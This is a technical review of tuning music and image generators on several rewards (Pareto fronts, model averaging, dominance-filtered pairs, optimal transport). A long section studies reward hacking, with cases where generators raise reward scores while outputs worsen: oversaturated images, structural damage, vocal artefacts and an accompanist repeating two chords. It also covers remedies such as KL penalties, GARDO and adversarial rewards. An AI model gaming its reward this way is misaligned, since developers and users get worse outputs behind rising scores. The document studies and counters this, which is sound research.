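One output dominates another if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outputs that no other output dominates. All three clips are on the front because switching from any one to another makes one quality worse. A clip with scores of 0.40 and 0.45 would not be on the front, because the balanced clip dominates it.

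On a graph of the two qualities, the balanced clip lies just inside the straight line joining the other two. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls points on the front that no weighted sum can select "unsupported". If the balanced clip had scored 0.55 on both qualities, it would lie outside the line and win whenever both weights were between 0.45 and 0.55. According to *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023), a weighted sum can reach every point on the front if the problem is convex, which here means that the front never curves inwards. If the whole front curves inwards, a weighted sum can reach only the extremes, according to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024). Adjusting the weights then makes the result jump from one extreme to the other.

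The problem is less severe for a generator because it makes many different outputs. Suppose the starting model makes the three clips equally often and the developer uses equal weights. The ideal tuned model still makes the balanced clip 23% of the time with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, but less than 1% with β = 0.01.

Average scores can hide this failure. If half the outputs are clean clips that ignore the prompt and half are noisy clips that fit it, the average is 0.5 for both sound quality and fit to the prompt. That is higher than the balanced clip's scores, even though no listener hears a balanced clip.

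The developer can use a different formula, such as the lower of the two scores, which ranks the balanced clip first. But with this formula, improving the quality that already scores higher doesn't raise the reward, and a score of 0.45 has to mean the same thing on both scales.

### LeVo: separate training, then averaging

A developer can avoid adding rewards together by training a separate model for each goal. Lei, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LeVo*, did this with a song generator that takes lyrics along with an optional description or reference recording. They had a language model write 20,000 sets of lyrics, generated several songs for each, and built three sets of preference pairs:

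- **Lyrics.** A speech recogniser counted the wrong speech sounds in each song. Two songs formed a pair if their counts differed by more than 40.
- **Prompt.** MuQ-MuLan measured how well each song matched the description or the reference recording. The winner had to lead by at least 0.1 and also reach a minimum score, so that it was a good match in its own right.
- **Musicality.** People ranked songs made from 4,000 of the lyrics. Lei and colleagues trained a reward model on the rankings that people agreed on, then used it to label the rest. They kept only pairs with a large gap in score, about 60,000 in all, setting the threshold so that the labels were more than 80% accurate.

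They trained three copies of the generator with DPO, one on each set, and then averaged the copies' parameters. If a parameter was 1.00 before tuning and became 1.06, 0.99 and 1.01 in the three copies, its average is 1.02. This works only because all three copies started from the same parameters.

| Training | Errors in sung lyrics | Similarity to description | Audiobox enjoyment | Distance from real music |
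|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 10.6% | 0.31 | 7.70 | 2.60 |
| Lyrics pairs | 6.5% | 0.30 | 7.72 | 2.85 |
| Prompt pairs | 10.3% | 0.34 | 7.75 | 2.89 |
| Musicality pairs | 11.2% | 0.32 | 7.78 | 2.63 |
| All pairs in one run | 7.5% | 0.33 | 7.76 | 2.75 |
| Average of the three models | 7.2% | 0.34 | 7.78 | 2.68 |

Each run improved its own target most. The musicality run made the sung lyrics slightly less accurate, an early sign of a conflict that later work also found. Averaging kept most of each gain. The averaged model contains only a third of the lyrics model's changes but achieves 83% of that model's reduction in lyric errors.

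Averaging is sometimes more harmful. When Lei and colleagues averaged only the lyrics and prompt models, the enjoyment score fell to 7.67, lower than either model's score and lower than the generator's score before preference training.

The averaged model did slightly better than the model trained in a single run on all the pairs. The test used only 20 sets of lyrics, with up to three songs for each, so differences such as 7.2% against 7.5% could easily be due to chance. Two of the measures are also similar to those used to select the training pairs.

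Ten music professionals provided more independent evidence. Preference training raised their average rating for overall quality from 3.18 to 3.42, for melody from 3.71 to 3.93 and for lyric accuracy from 3.18 to 3.38, with margins of error below 0.1. Their ratings of sound quality hardly changed. But they didn't rate the model trained on all the pairs in one run, so their ratings support preference training in general but don't show whether averaging is better.

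### DiffRhythm 2: conflicting goals in the same run

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffRhythm 2*, argue that averaging holds back each individual ability, and that the problem grows with the number of models. They had four goals for their song generator, which were musicality, similarity to the requested style, accurate lyrics and audio quality. They first trained a model on each goal separately and observed these side effects:

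| Goal of the run | Tended to help | Tended to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate lyrics | – | Musicality |
| Audio quality | Accurate lyrics | Similarity to the requested style |
| Similarity to the requested style | Musicality | – |

The conflict between lyrics and musicality is plausible, because words that a singer stretches or slurs for effect are harder for a speech recogniser to identify. A generator rewarded only for recognisable words could learn to sing them plainly.

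Jiang and colleagues combined conflicting goals in the same training run. One run paired musicality with accurate lyrics, and the other paired style with audio quality. In each run, the winning song had to do well on both goals. They write that the loser had to "satisfy at least one" of them, but they also describe three kinds of loser in equal numbers. This makes sense only if the loser had to fail at least one goal (the first, the second or both).

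A song with clear words and a dull tune could be a winner in a run for lyrics alone, but it is a loser in the combined run, so the generator can't improve its results by giving up melody for clearer words. The developers put the goals that help each other in different runs, which should make the two resulting models more compatible when they are merged.

| Training | Errors in sung lyrics | Similarity to description | SongEval musicality | Audiobox usefulness |
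|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 27% | 0.34 | 3.46 | 7.56 |
| Four separate runs, merged | 18% | 0.37 | 3.57 | 7.64 |
| Two combined runs, merged | 13% | 0.40 | 3.93 | 7.59 |

Merging four models raised musicality less than a quarter as much as the combined runs did. Jiang and colleagues report that the four-way merge was worse on every measure except Audiobox's usefulness score, which was slightly better.

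The new method merges fewer models and also has stricter rules for choosing pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed to the improvement. Merging two models trained on arbitrary pairings of the goals, such as musicality with style, would help to separate the two effects. The scores are all automatic, so they don't show whether listeners would notice the improvement.

### Pairs with a winner on every quality

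If stricter pairs help, a developer could require the winner of each pair to score higher on every reward. *MR-FlowDPO* does this for instrumental music with three automatic rewards. CLAP measures text adherence and Audiobox measures production quality. The third reward, meant to capture musical coherence, comes from a network that sorts short moments of music into 1,024 types. It is high when each moment clearly belongs to one type. Silence and noise can also score highly, so the researchers excluded clips with very high scores.

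The researchers generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 descriptions and calculated the difference between the two clips on each reward for all 120 possible pairs. A clip qualified as the winner of a pair if its lead on one reward was larger than 95% of the differences on that reward, and its lead on each of the other two was larger than the median difference. Comparing each lead with typical differences on the same reward avoids adding scores that have different scales. For each of the three rewards, the researchers then took 30,000 pairs with a large lead on that reward, or 90,000 pairs in total.

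They also wrote the reward levels into the prompt, with phrases such as "Audio quality is 8.24". During training, these numbers were the winning clip's scores. To generate new music with the tuned model, they entered values from the top 1% of winners, in effect asking for music that was exceptionally good on every reward.

The table shows how each part contributed. Tempo variation measures how much the estimated speed changes from one 3.3-second stretch to the next, so a lower number means a steadier rhythm.

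| Training | Production quality | Similarity to description | Tempo variation | Distance from real music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.58 | 0.33 | 7.77 | 0.78 |
| Text reward only | 7.80 | 0.38 | 8.40 | 1.04 |
| Text and production quality | 8.33 | 0.35 | 8.06 | 1.99 |
| All three rewards | 8.26 | 0.37 | 6.00 | 1.76 |
| All three, winner need not lead on all | 7.99 | 0.37 | 6.84 | 0.76 |
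| All three, no reward levels in the prompt | 8.20 | 0.35 | 7.30 | 2.10 |

Training on text adherence alone made the rhythm less steady, and the coherence reward reversed this. Replacing that reward with Audiobox's enjoyment score raised tempo variation to 8.19, although enjoyment itself improved. Enjoyment overlaps heavily with production quality, so it added little new information. Much of the improvement in rhythm depended on the reward levels in the prompt.

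Requiring a lead on every reward improved both production quality and rhythm, but it moved the output further from real music on a statistical measure. Listeners still preferred the results. In a test on 100 prompts, the smaller of two tuned models beat its pre-tuning version more often than it lost, by 25 percentage points with a margin of error of 12. The larger model gained 43 points on audio quality and 17 on musicality, but only 2 on text adherence, which could be due to chance.

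*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a milder rule for images and videos. It groups its checklist questions into dimensions, such as composition and fidelity for images, or stability and motion for videos. The winner must have a higher total score and be no worse on any dimension.

This rule discards a lot of data. Eight images for each of about 63,000 prompts gave 1.76 million possible pairs, of which 760,000 (43%) qualified. For video, four clips for each of about 22,000 prompts gave roughly 132,000 possible pairs, and the researchers kept about 9,400 (7%). Some of those losses may come from requiring a minimum gap in the total score. More dimensions also make the rule harder to satisfy. If the dimensions were unrelated and had no ties, one image would win on all five in only 6% of pairs, and on all nine in 0.4%. Far more pairs qualify in practice because scores on the dimensions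 are correlated and ties are common.

Xu and colleagues tested the rule by training a video generator on about 5,000 pairs selected with it and a similar number selected by total score alone. In 28% of the pairs selected by total score, the winner was worse on at least one dimension.

| Training | Text adherence | Motion | Consistency with physics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 1.733 | 0.053 | 0.344 | 4.303 |
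| Pairs chosen by total score | 1.697 | 0.034 | 0.356 | 4.515 |
| Winner not worse on any dimension | 1.766 | 0.042 | 0.356 | 4.573 |

With the rule, text adherence improved instead of falling, and motion fell by 21% instead of 36%. The rule can't completely prevent the loss of motion because it only controls which examples the generator learns from. If most winners are steadier than the losers but have the same amount of motion, the generator may still learn to make steadier videos by reducing motion.

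An even stricter rule, which required the winner to be no worse on any question, worked less well. Xu and colleagues got a total of 4.514 with it, no better than with pairs chosen by total score. To find enough pairs, they had to accept smaller gaps in the total, so the winners and losers probably differed less clearly. The same reward model selected the pairs and produced the scores, so all these totals are weaker evidence than a listening or viewing test would be.

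When one output in a pair is better on every quality, anyone who adds up the qualities with positive weights will prefer it. Training on such pairs therefore has the advantage of not favouring either a listener who cares most about hiss or one who cares most about fit to the prompt, provided that both want less hiss and a better fit.

But these pairs contain no information about trade-offs. In the "upbeat workout music" example, the piano piece is cleaner and the electronic track fits the prompt better. Both rules would discard this pair, although a listener's choice would show how much hiss that listener will accept. Usable pairs also become scarcer as the generator improves. If all its outputs were on the Pareto front, none would dominate another, and no pairs would remain.

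### Pareto-guided optimal transport

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, use the front itself as the target. Their method tunes an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, on several rewards without giving them explicit weights. They argue that prompts differ in how high an image can score, so each prompt needs its own target. The main steps are:

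1. Generate 50 images for each prompt and score them on every reward.
2. Keep the images that no other image dominates. These approximate the Pareto front for that prompt.
3. During training, generate new images for the prompt and find those that the front dominates.
4. Match these images to points on the front at the lowest total cost, where the cost of a match is the squared distance between the two sets of scores.
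5. Adjust the generator to reduce that cost.

Step 4 is an optimal transport problem, named after the problem of moving material between places at the lowest cost. Suppose the front has two points, at (0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.5), and two new images score (0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4). If the first image is matched to the first point and the second to the second, the squared distances add up to 0.17 + 0.17 = 0.34. The opposite matching gives 0.50. The method therefore uses the first matching and moves each image towards its matched point, so the generator can keep both kinds of balance between the rewards.

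Earlier methods subtract the weighted total from a constant that is the same for every prompt. That constant has no effect on how training changes the generator, because only differences in the loss matter, so it does not explain the methods' problems, although Ba and colleagues blame it for them. A better explanation is that the earlier loss keeps falling without limit as scores rise, while a squared distance stops driving scores up once an image reaches its target.

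After this first phase, the generator searches its own new images for better targets. By then, the developers have removed any reward that GPT-4o has linked to visible damage in the images. In the main run, this left two of the four rewards, ICT and HP. In earlier tests, each had predicted people's choices about 88% of the time, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP, a measure of text–image similarity.

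The next table shows the share of images that scored higher than the original model's, on each reward and on all four at once.

| Training | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 51% | 52% | 47% | 83% | 12.7% |
| Weighted sum, ICT and HP weighted four times as much | 52% | 57% | 44% | 80% | 12.4% |
| Average of four separately tuned models | 51% | 54% | 42% | 82% | 11.2% |
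| HP only | 52% | 90% | 44% | 57% | 13.7% |
| Optimal transport | 56% | 85% | 44% | 62% | 17.1% |

The weighted sums show that weights can give little control over how much each reward improves. HPS improved far more than the other rewards when all the weights were equal, and also when ICT and HP had four times its weight. Optimal transport did best on all four rewards at once, but only about one in six of its images improved on every reward. Most of its images matched the prompt less well than the original model's, as measured by CLIP.

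Human annotators preferred images from this method to the original model's 76% of the time, and to those from one of the weighted sums 80% of the time. They preferred them to images from the model tuned on HP alone only 61% of the time, so choosing one good reward probably accounts for much of the benefit. The study used 300 prompts but may have made fewer comparisons than that, because all seven published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 93. With 93 comparisons, the 61% would have a margin of error of about ten points.

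The rewards' different scales also still partly affect the method. Ba and colleagues examined three prompts at step 300 of training. The standard deviation of each prompt's scores was between 0.06 and 0.09 for ICT and below 0.001 for HP. Without rescaling, HP would hardly affect the squared distance. Any rescaling changes how much each reward counts, so it works like a set of weights.

### Choosing the trade-off

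An algorithm can find the Pareto front, but the front doesn't determine which of its points to choose. If the clean clip, the noisy clip and the balanced clip are all on the front, someone still has to choose among them.

Developers make that choice at a different point in each method. LeVo's developers chose to average the three models equally. Lyric errors were 7.2% with that average and 8.3% with only the lyrics and musicality models, each counting for half. In MR-FlowDPO, the choice lies partly in setting the minimum leads and taking the same number of pairs for each reward. VisionReward's developers made it when they grouped questions into dimensions, because a winner can be worse on one question if it makes up for that on another in the same dimension. In Ba and colleagues' method, removing CLIP meant accepting less protection for text adherence. Setting a minimum standard for one quality,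 or letting a low score on it rule out an output, is the same kind of choice.

Developers can also let users choose the balance between rewards. LeVo's proportions can change without further training, so a songwriter who needs to hear every word could increase the lyrics model's share, and someone who wants background music could reduce it. Each new setting requires mixing the three models' parameters again. Reward levels in the prompt, as in MR-FlowDPO, would be easier to change. But that experiment set all three rewards high, so it doesn't show whether the generator would follow a request for very accurate text and rougher sound. Either control still needs a default setting, so the developer decides the trade-off for users who never change it.

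## When a higher reward means worse output

Whatever balance a developer chooses between several rewards, training raises a score, and the score can go up while the outputs get worse.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking is a rise in the reward score while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a stricter, formal condition. Write Q(π) for the average true quality of a generator π, and π₀ for the starting model. A reward is hackable if some generator π that maximises it has

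Q(π) < Q(π₀)

Maximizing the reward can leave the developer with a worse generator than before. The two definitions give different results for a run that improves the music for 1,000 steps and then loses half of that gain while the reward keeps rising. The later steps are reward hacking by the first definition, but the final model still passes the formal test because it is better than the starting one.

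Nobody can measure true quality directly, so most studies substitute automatic scores that played no part in training.

A trade-off that people accept isn't reward hacking. If fine-tuning makes a model's audio slightly rougher but its melodies much better, and listeners prefer the new clips, then the output has improved overall despite the lower sound quality.

A generator can lose variety even when trained with a perfect reward model, because the model scores each clip separately. This counts as reward hacking only if the developer meant the reward to cover variety.

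A reward model can be inaccurate without being hacked, as MusicRL's 60% accuracy and 74% win rate showed. Hacking depends on some kind of output consistently scoring too high, not on scattered errors. Conversely, a reward model may predict votes on ordinary clips very well but fail on strange clips that appear only during training, because nobody voted on clips like them.

### Why a single score invites it

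Suppose listeners care equally about a strong rhythm and a clean recording, with weights of 0.5 each. In the voting data, the two clips in a pair usually have the same amount of hiss, so hiss rarely affects the vote. The reward model might then learn a weight of 0.5 for rhythm and only 0.05 for cleanness. If training improves rhythm by 1 point and worsens cleanness by 2, the reward rises by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, while the value to listeners falls by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The reward model could still predict the original votes almost perfectly, because so few of them depended on hiss.

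Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found a gap between image rewards and image quality. They collected 202 pairs of generated images, each pairing an intact image with one that had visible damage, such as a distorted object, and checked which image each reward scored higher.

| Reward | What it judges | Sound image higher | Tie | Damaged image higher |
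|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Aesthetic Score | Beauty | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| GDino | Whether the requested objects are present | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | Match to the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS was trained on people's choices, but it did little better than chance on faults that most people would notice. Aesthetic Score tended to score the damaged images higher. GDino and ORM usually gave the damaged and undamaged images the same score, so a generator trained on them loses almost no reward for deforming an object that remains recognisable.

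### TuneJury as a training target

Kim and colleagues used TuneJury, their single-score music reward model, to select and adjust clips and to train a generator. They judged the results using only two kinds of automatic measure, text–audio similarity and statistical distances from a set of 706 real instrumental tracks.

Kim and colleagues generated up to 32 clips per prompt with each of four generators and kept the clip with the highest TuneJury score. Adding candidates can't lower the highest score, so its rise isn't evidence of better quality. Going from 4 candidates to 8 raised the score by 0.18 to 0.29 points, while going from 16 to 32 raised it by only 0.06 to 0.14.

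The other measures disagreed with one another. For the medium-sized version of MusicGen, the distance from real music fell from 0.411 to 0.372 when calculated using one audio network's features, but rose from 3.88 to 4.60 using another's. For two other generators, a third measure of distance improved at first, then worsened as the number of candidates rose to 32. The selected clips were more varied than clips produced without selection, so a loss of variety wasn't the cause.

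The researchers adjusted clips by changing the random noise the generator starts from, leaving its parameters fixed. They ran the generator, calculated which change to the noise would raise TuneJury's score, made that change, and repeated this five times. They tried this method on TangoFlux and SAO-small, a compact music generator.

Researchers made 900 clips, kept the 90 with the highest scores, and trained a generator called FluxAudio-S on those for 5,000 steps. They repeated the experiment at three learning rates, which set how far each step moves the parameters.

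| Generator | TuneJury score | Distance from real music | Text–audio similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | −0.98 | 4.26 | 0.150 |
| TangoFlux, adjusted noise | 0.58 | 2.05 | 0.193 |
| SAO-small | 0.16 | 1.07 | 0.196 |
| SAO-small, adjusted noise | 0.40 | 1.57 | 0.189 |
| FluxAudio-S | −0.26 | 1.76 | 0.092 |
| FluxAudio-S, low learning rate | −0.10 | 2.05 | 0.111 |
| FluxAudio-S, medium learning rate | 0.11 | 2.04 | 0.120 |
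| FluxAudio-S, high learning rate | 0.15 | 2.43 | 0.116 |

TangoFlux improved on every measure, but it had plenty of room to improve. Its starting score was very low, perhaps because its developers built it for sound effects as well as music. SAO-small started higher, and as its score rose, its clips moved away from real music and matched their prompts slightly less well. The evidence for this drift is weak, since it rests on 30 prompts, and Kim and colleagues warn that whether the measured distance from real music rises or falls depends on the software version.

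In the training runs, the medium learning rate raised the reward more than twice as much as the low rate did, at about the same distance from real music. The high rate added only another 0.05 points of reward and more than doubled the extra distance. Kim and colleagues call this both a trade-off and reward exploitation. The distance alone isn't enough to tell which it is, because an earlier music generator, MR-FlowDPO, also moved away from real music and listeners preferred the result. A blind listening test on the three trained models would be more informative.

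The TuneJury paper also argues that the divergence between reward and realism is evidence that TuneJury measures a real preference. That doesn't follow, since a score for loudness could diverge from realism in the same way.

After three rounds of the low-rate training, the average score had fallen to −0.43, below the untrained model's −0.26, and the distance had grown to 2.74. This isn't reward hacking, because the reward fell. Kim and colleagues point out that each round selected clips from a model that had already narrowed, with nothing to broaden it again.

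*Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* describes a clearer exploit. It trained a generator on instrumental music with a TuneJury score attached to each clip, so that a high score could be requested later. When the scores came from the original recordings, including any vocals, the generator learned to add vocal-like artefacts to instrumental music. The distance between its output and real instrumental tracks was 0.515, compared with 0.337 when the scores came from the instrumental part alone.

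TuneJury's training data may explain this. In the Music Arena data, clips from pairs with lyrics scored 0.98 on average, while clips from pairs without lyrics scored 0.54. Kim and colleagues attribute this gap to commercial systems such as Suno and Udio, which made most of the clips with lyrics. If voters preferred those systems for many reasons, the reward model could learn to treat traces of singing as a sign of quality.

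### The accompanist that kept playing two chords

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that adds chords to a melody while a musician plays it. The model must choose each chord before hearing the note that goes with it. It learned first from written music and then through reinforcement learning.

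The rewards in this study came mostly from networks trained to tell real pairs of melody and chords from mismatched ones. The researchers also penalised long silences, invalid output, stopping early and playing the same chord more than four times in a row. None of the rewards came from human votes.

The harmony score is the share of time the melody note belongs to the current chord. The variety score estimates the effective number of different chord progressions across all accompaniments.

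| Training | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Written music only | 37% | 29.5 |
| ReaLchords, an earlier method with coherence rewards | 48% | 21.0 |
| New method without its adversarial reward | 48% | 20.8 |
| New method with its adversarial reward | 50% | 26.6 |
| Real accompaniments | 73% | 27.9 |

Coherence rewards improved harmony but cut variety by nearly a third. A few simple chords fit many melodies, so the model could score well by repeating them. Wu and colleagues call this reward hacking, which is fair because a good accompanist needs variety as well as correct harmony. The KL penalty in these runs didn't prevent the loss of variety, but its strength was only 0.001, so a stronger one might have helped.

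The adversarial reward comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the model's chord sequences from real ones. If the discriminator gives a sequence a probability D of being real, the extra reward is −log(1 − D), so a sequence rated 90% likely to be real gets 2.3 and one rated 10% likely gets 0.1. Two chords repeated for a whole song are easy to recognise as artificial, so they get little reward. The discriminator keeps learning as the model changes, which makes it harder for the model to settle on a new way to exploit the reward. If the discriminator learned too fast, every sequence from the model would get almost no reward, and the model would have no signal showing how to improve. After a warm-up, the researchers therefore update the discriminator only when the model's recent adversarial reward averages more than 1.

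This remedy requires examples of real music but no description of the failure. It also pulls the model towards existing music, and giving it too much weight does harm. Doubling the weight lowered harmony from 50% to 46%.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems without knowing which was which. They rated the new method highest on average for how well the harmony matched, how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

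This test didn't include the version without the adversarial reward. Compared with the new method, ReaLchords also trained on one dataset instead of three and lacked a term that encourages varied choices. The ratings therefore support the new method as a whole, while the simulations isolate the effect of the adversarial reward.

### Saturated colours and rigid faces

Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro on each of three rewards (HPS, GDino and ORM) and on HPS and GDino together. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, and the scores in that run began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. GDino and ORM led to plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle. All the runs produced structural damage, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. Combining HPS with GDino made the improvements steadier but didn't remove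 the damage.

The effect depended on the size of the generator. GPT-4o scored the images for realism from 0 to 1. Training on HPS raised the smaller Janus-Pro's score from 0.36 to 0.45 but lowered the larger one's from 0.55 to 0.47. TangoFlux and SAO-small differed in a similar way. A weak generator has many faults that the reward detects, so training can raise the reward by fixing them. A stronger generator has fewer such faults left, so more of any further increase may come from the reward's errors.

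In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed the process over a long training run. They built a reward model from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and trained it on the same preference data as HPSv3, a newer version of HPS. They then used each reward model to tune a copy of the same generator, with a KL penalty of 0.01. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash scored images for 2,048 prompts.

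The average DiT-Reward score rose from −0.94 to 5.06. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 6 means the tuned model's images should beat the starting model's more than 99% of the time. The outside judges found a much smaller improvement. GPT-5 gave the starting model 7.29 out of 10, and its scores for the DiT-Reward model averaged 7.41 over the run. The outside scores peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising.

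By about step 1,020, the images from both tuned models had visibly degraded. Faces and objects became rigid and front-facing, invented details accumulated, and the images converged on a few styles. HPSv3 also led to excessive contrast and saturation, while DiT-Reward led to muted colours and unrequested faces. Since both reward models learned from the same votes, these differences must come from the networks and how they were built. The shared stiffness could come from the votes or from the training method.

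Yang and colleagues looked at the images and found that they had become alike. GPT-5 and Gemini scored one image at a time, so their scores couldn't measure this similarity.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits how far the generator can move from the starting model, whether the change is useful or harmful. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to make a damaged image and a sound one, and the reward wrongly scores the damaged one 0.1 points higher. The ideal tuned model then makes the damaged image about 12 times as often as the sound one if the penalty's weight, β, is 0.04, and about 22,000 times as often if β is 0.01.

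He et al. measured this effect by training an image generator on two automatic checks, one for correctly written text and one for the right objects in the right arrangement. Neither check is a human preference score. Their several outside measures included HPSv3, which was not used in training. They measured variety as the average difference between images generated from the same prompt.

| Training | Score on the trained check | HPSv3 | Variety |
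|---|---|---|---|
| **Text check:** starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| **Object check:** starting model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty, both runs meet the formal test for hacking if HPSv3 stands in for true quality. The ordinary KL penalty prevented this but also removed much of the gain on the check used for training. It can also block new abilities. In a separate experiment, a generator trained to draw one to nine objects was then asked for ten. It drew the right number 28% of the time without a penalty and 9% with a strong one.

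Early stopping is the simpler precaution, and it limits the damage just as indiscriminately. MusicRL's developers used it to avoid over-training and chose when to stop partly by listening. In the DiT-Reward run, the reward did not show when to stop. Neither precaution requires a description of the failure, but early stopping requires a person or an outside score that can detect it.

### Remedies that rely on a second opinion

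GARDO applies the KL penalty only to outputs whose reward looks suspicious. For each image, He and colleagues calculate the share of the batch that it beats on the training reward, then subtract the average share that it beats on two other reward models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. When the training reward scores written text, an image that beats 95% of the batch on that reward but only 30% and 40% on the other two has a gap of 0.60, while one that beats 95%, 90% and 80% has a gap of 0.10. The penalty applies to roughly the 10% of images with the largest gaps.

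GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model in the penalty with a recent copy of the generator. This lets the generator keep improving but removes any fixed limit on how far it can move from the original.

The diversity term compares images made for the same prompt. If an image scores above average, GARDO multiplies its weight in training by its distance from the most similar image in the group. If two such images have the same score, one at a distance of 0.30 gets six times the weight of a near-copy at 0.05. The term doesn't apply to images that score below average, so it doesn't reward bad images for being unusual. On the object check, adding this term raised variety from 20.0 to 25.0.

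GARDO matched or nearly matched the unpenalised runs on the checks used in training, and avoided most of the damage seen in those runs. But on the object check, its HPSv3 score fell below the starting model's, whereas the ordinary KL penalty raised the score.

GARDO can detect a failure that the developers didn't anticipate, but only if the two other reward models score it low. In Hong and colleagues' test, Aesthetic Score gave the damaged image the higher score more often than the undamaged one, and ImageReward ranked nearly a third of pairs wrongly. GARDO could therefore miss much of the structural damage that appeared in all of Hong and colleagues' runs.

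*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single learned score with a written list of criteria. The method starts from 256 pairs of images that people have compared. An AI model explains each choice and turns the explanation into general criteria. A second model estimates the probability that each image meets each criterion. A regression then weights the criteria, as in VisionReward, and drops those that add little. The first model examines pairs that the list still ranks wrongly and proposes new criteria, and the process repeats. The reward is the weighted sum of the probabilities.

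In one example, the prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person to the picture, and the image still got a high score. A criterion about the requested objects lets the developer see that failure.

The next table shows scores on two tests of how well images follow detailed prompts.

| Training | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
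|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Criteria learned from HPSv3's data | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Training on HPSv3 raised the generator's score on one test and lowered it on the other, while training on the learned criteria raised both. Thirty people also chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts, and they picked the one from AutoRubric-T2I 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The published margin of error of four points is probably too small, because it seems to treat all 600 choices as independent even though there were only 20 prompts.

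AutoRubric-T2I can discover criteria that nobody thought to write down, but only for failures that appear in its preference pairs. Stiff, frontal faces that emerge after 1,000 steps of training may be absent from pairs that people judged before training. Collecting new comparisons during training would help.

### Fixes for a known failure

Once developers know what has gone wrong, they can target it directly. Hong and colleagues labelled about 200 images as damaged or undamaged and used them to refine the question that a vision model answers about each image. The probability that the model answers "no damage" becomes an extra reward, ArtifactReward, which ranked the undamaged image higher in 80% of test pairs. Adding it to HPS raised the larger Janus-Pro's realism score from 0.47 to 0.66 but lowered its beauty score from 0.65 to 0.58. The trade-off could be acceptable, since some of the earlier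 beauty score came from oversaturated colour. But GPT-4o gave these scores, and viewers might weigh the change differently.

Scoring only the instrumental part of a recording is the same kind of fix, because the developers had to notice the false vocals first. The generator still occasionally produced vocal-like sounds, and the developers ran each finished clip through vocal-removal software three times.

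Rules can be necessary too. When Wu and colleagues removed all their penalties but kept the adversarial reward, the accompaniment model produced invalid chord sequences. But a rule covers only the failure it was written to prevent. ReaLchords had been trained with the penalty for playing one chord more than four times in a row, which a model can avoid by alternating between two chords.

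## Five million votes on images: what more data adds

A reward model trained on more votes should make fewer errors for a generator to exploit. Arena, the company behind the chatbot comparison site LMArena, has tested this with images. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained a reward model on about five million votes from the site's visitors and used it to tune two strong image generators, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4.

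### How much the extra votes helped

The votes date from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover images from more than 100 generators. Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and poor prompts. They then added a layer that produces one Bradley–Terry score to Qwen3.6-27B, an existing model that processes text and images. They trained the model on each pair once, making small random changes to brightness, contrast and colour so that it would rely less on them.

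To measure the effect of data size, they saved copies of the reward model during training and tuned FLUX.2 with each copy. The tuning also used two other rewards, one for including requested content and one for leaving out unrequested content. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, then compared the tuned generator's images with the original's on 1,000 prompts from Arena users. It judged each pair in both orders, and conflicting answers counted as half a win.

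| Votes seen by the reward model | Win rate against the original FLUX.2 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| All | 64.2% |

The first tenfold increase in data raised the win rate by 7 points, and the next fiftyfold increase raised it by only 3.5. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so part of the last rise could be due to chance.

The first rise is clearer but harder to interpret. Each update to the reward model used about 1,000 pairs, so the copy trained on 10,000 votes had received only about ten updates. A developer with 10,000 votes could train on them several times and would probably get a better reward model. The table therefore shows the progress of one training run more than the value of a dataset of each size.

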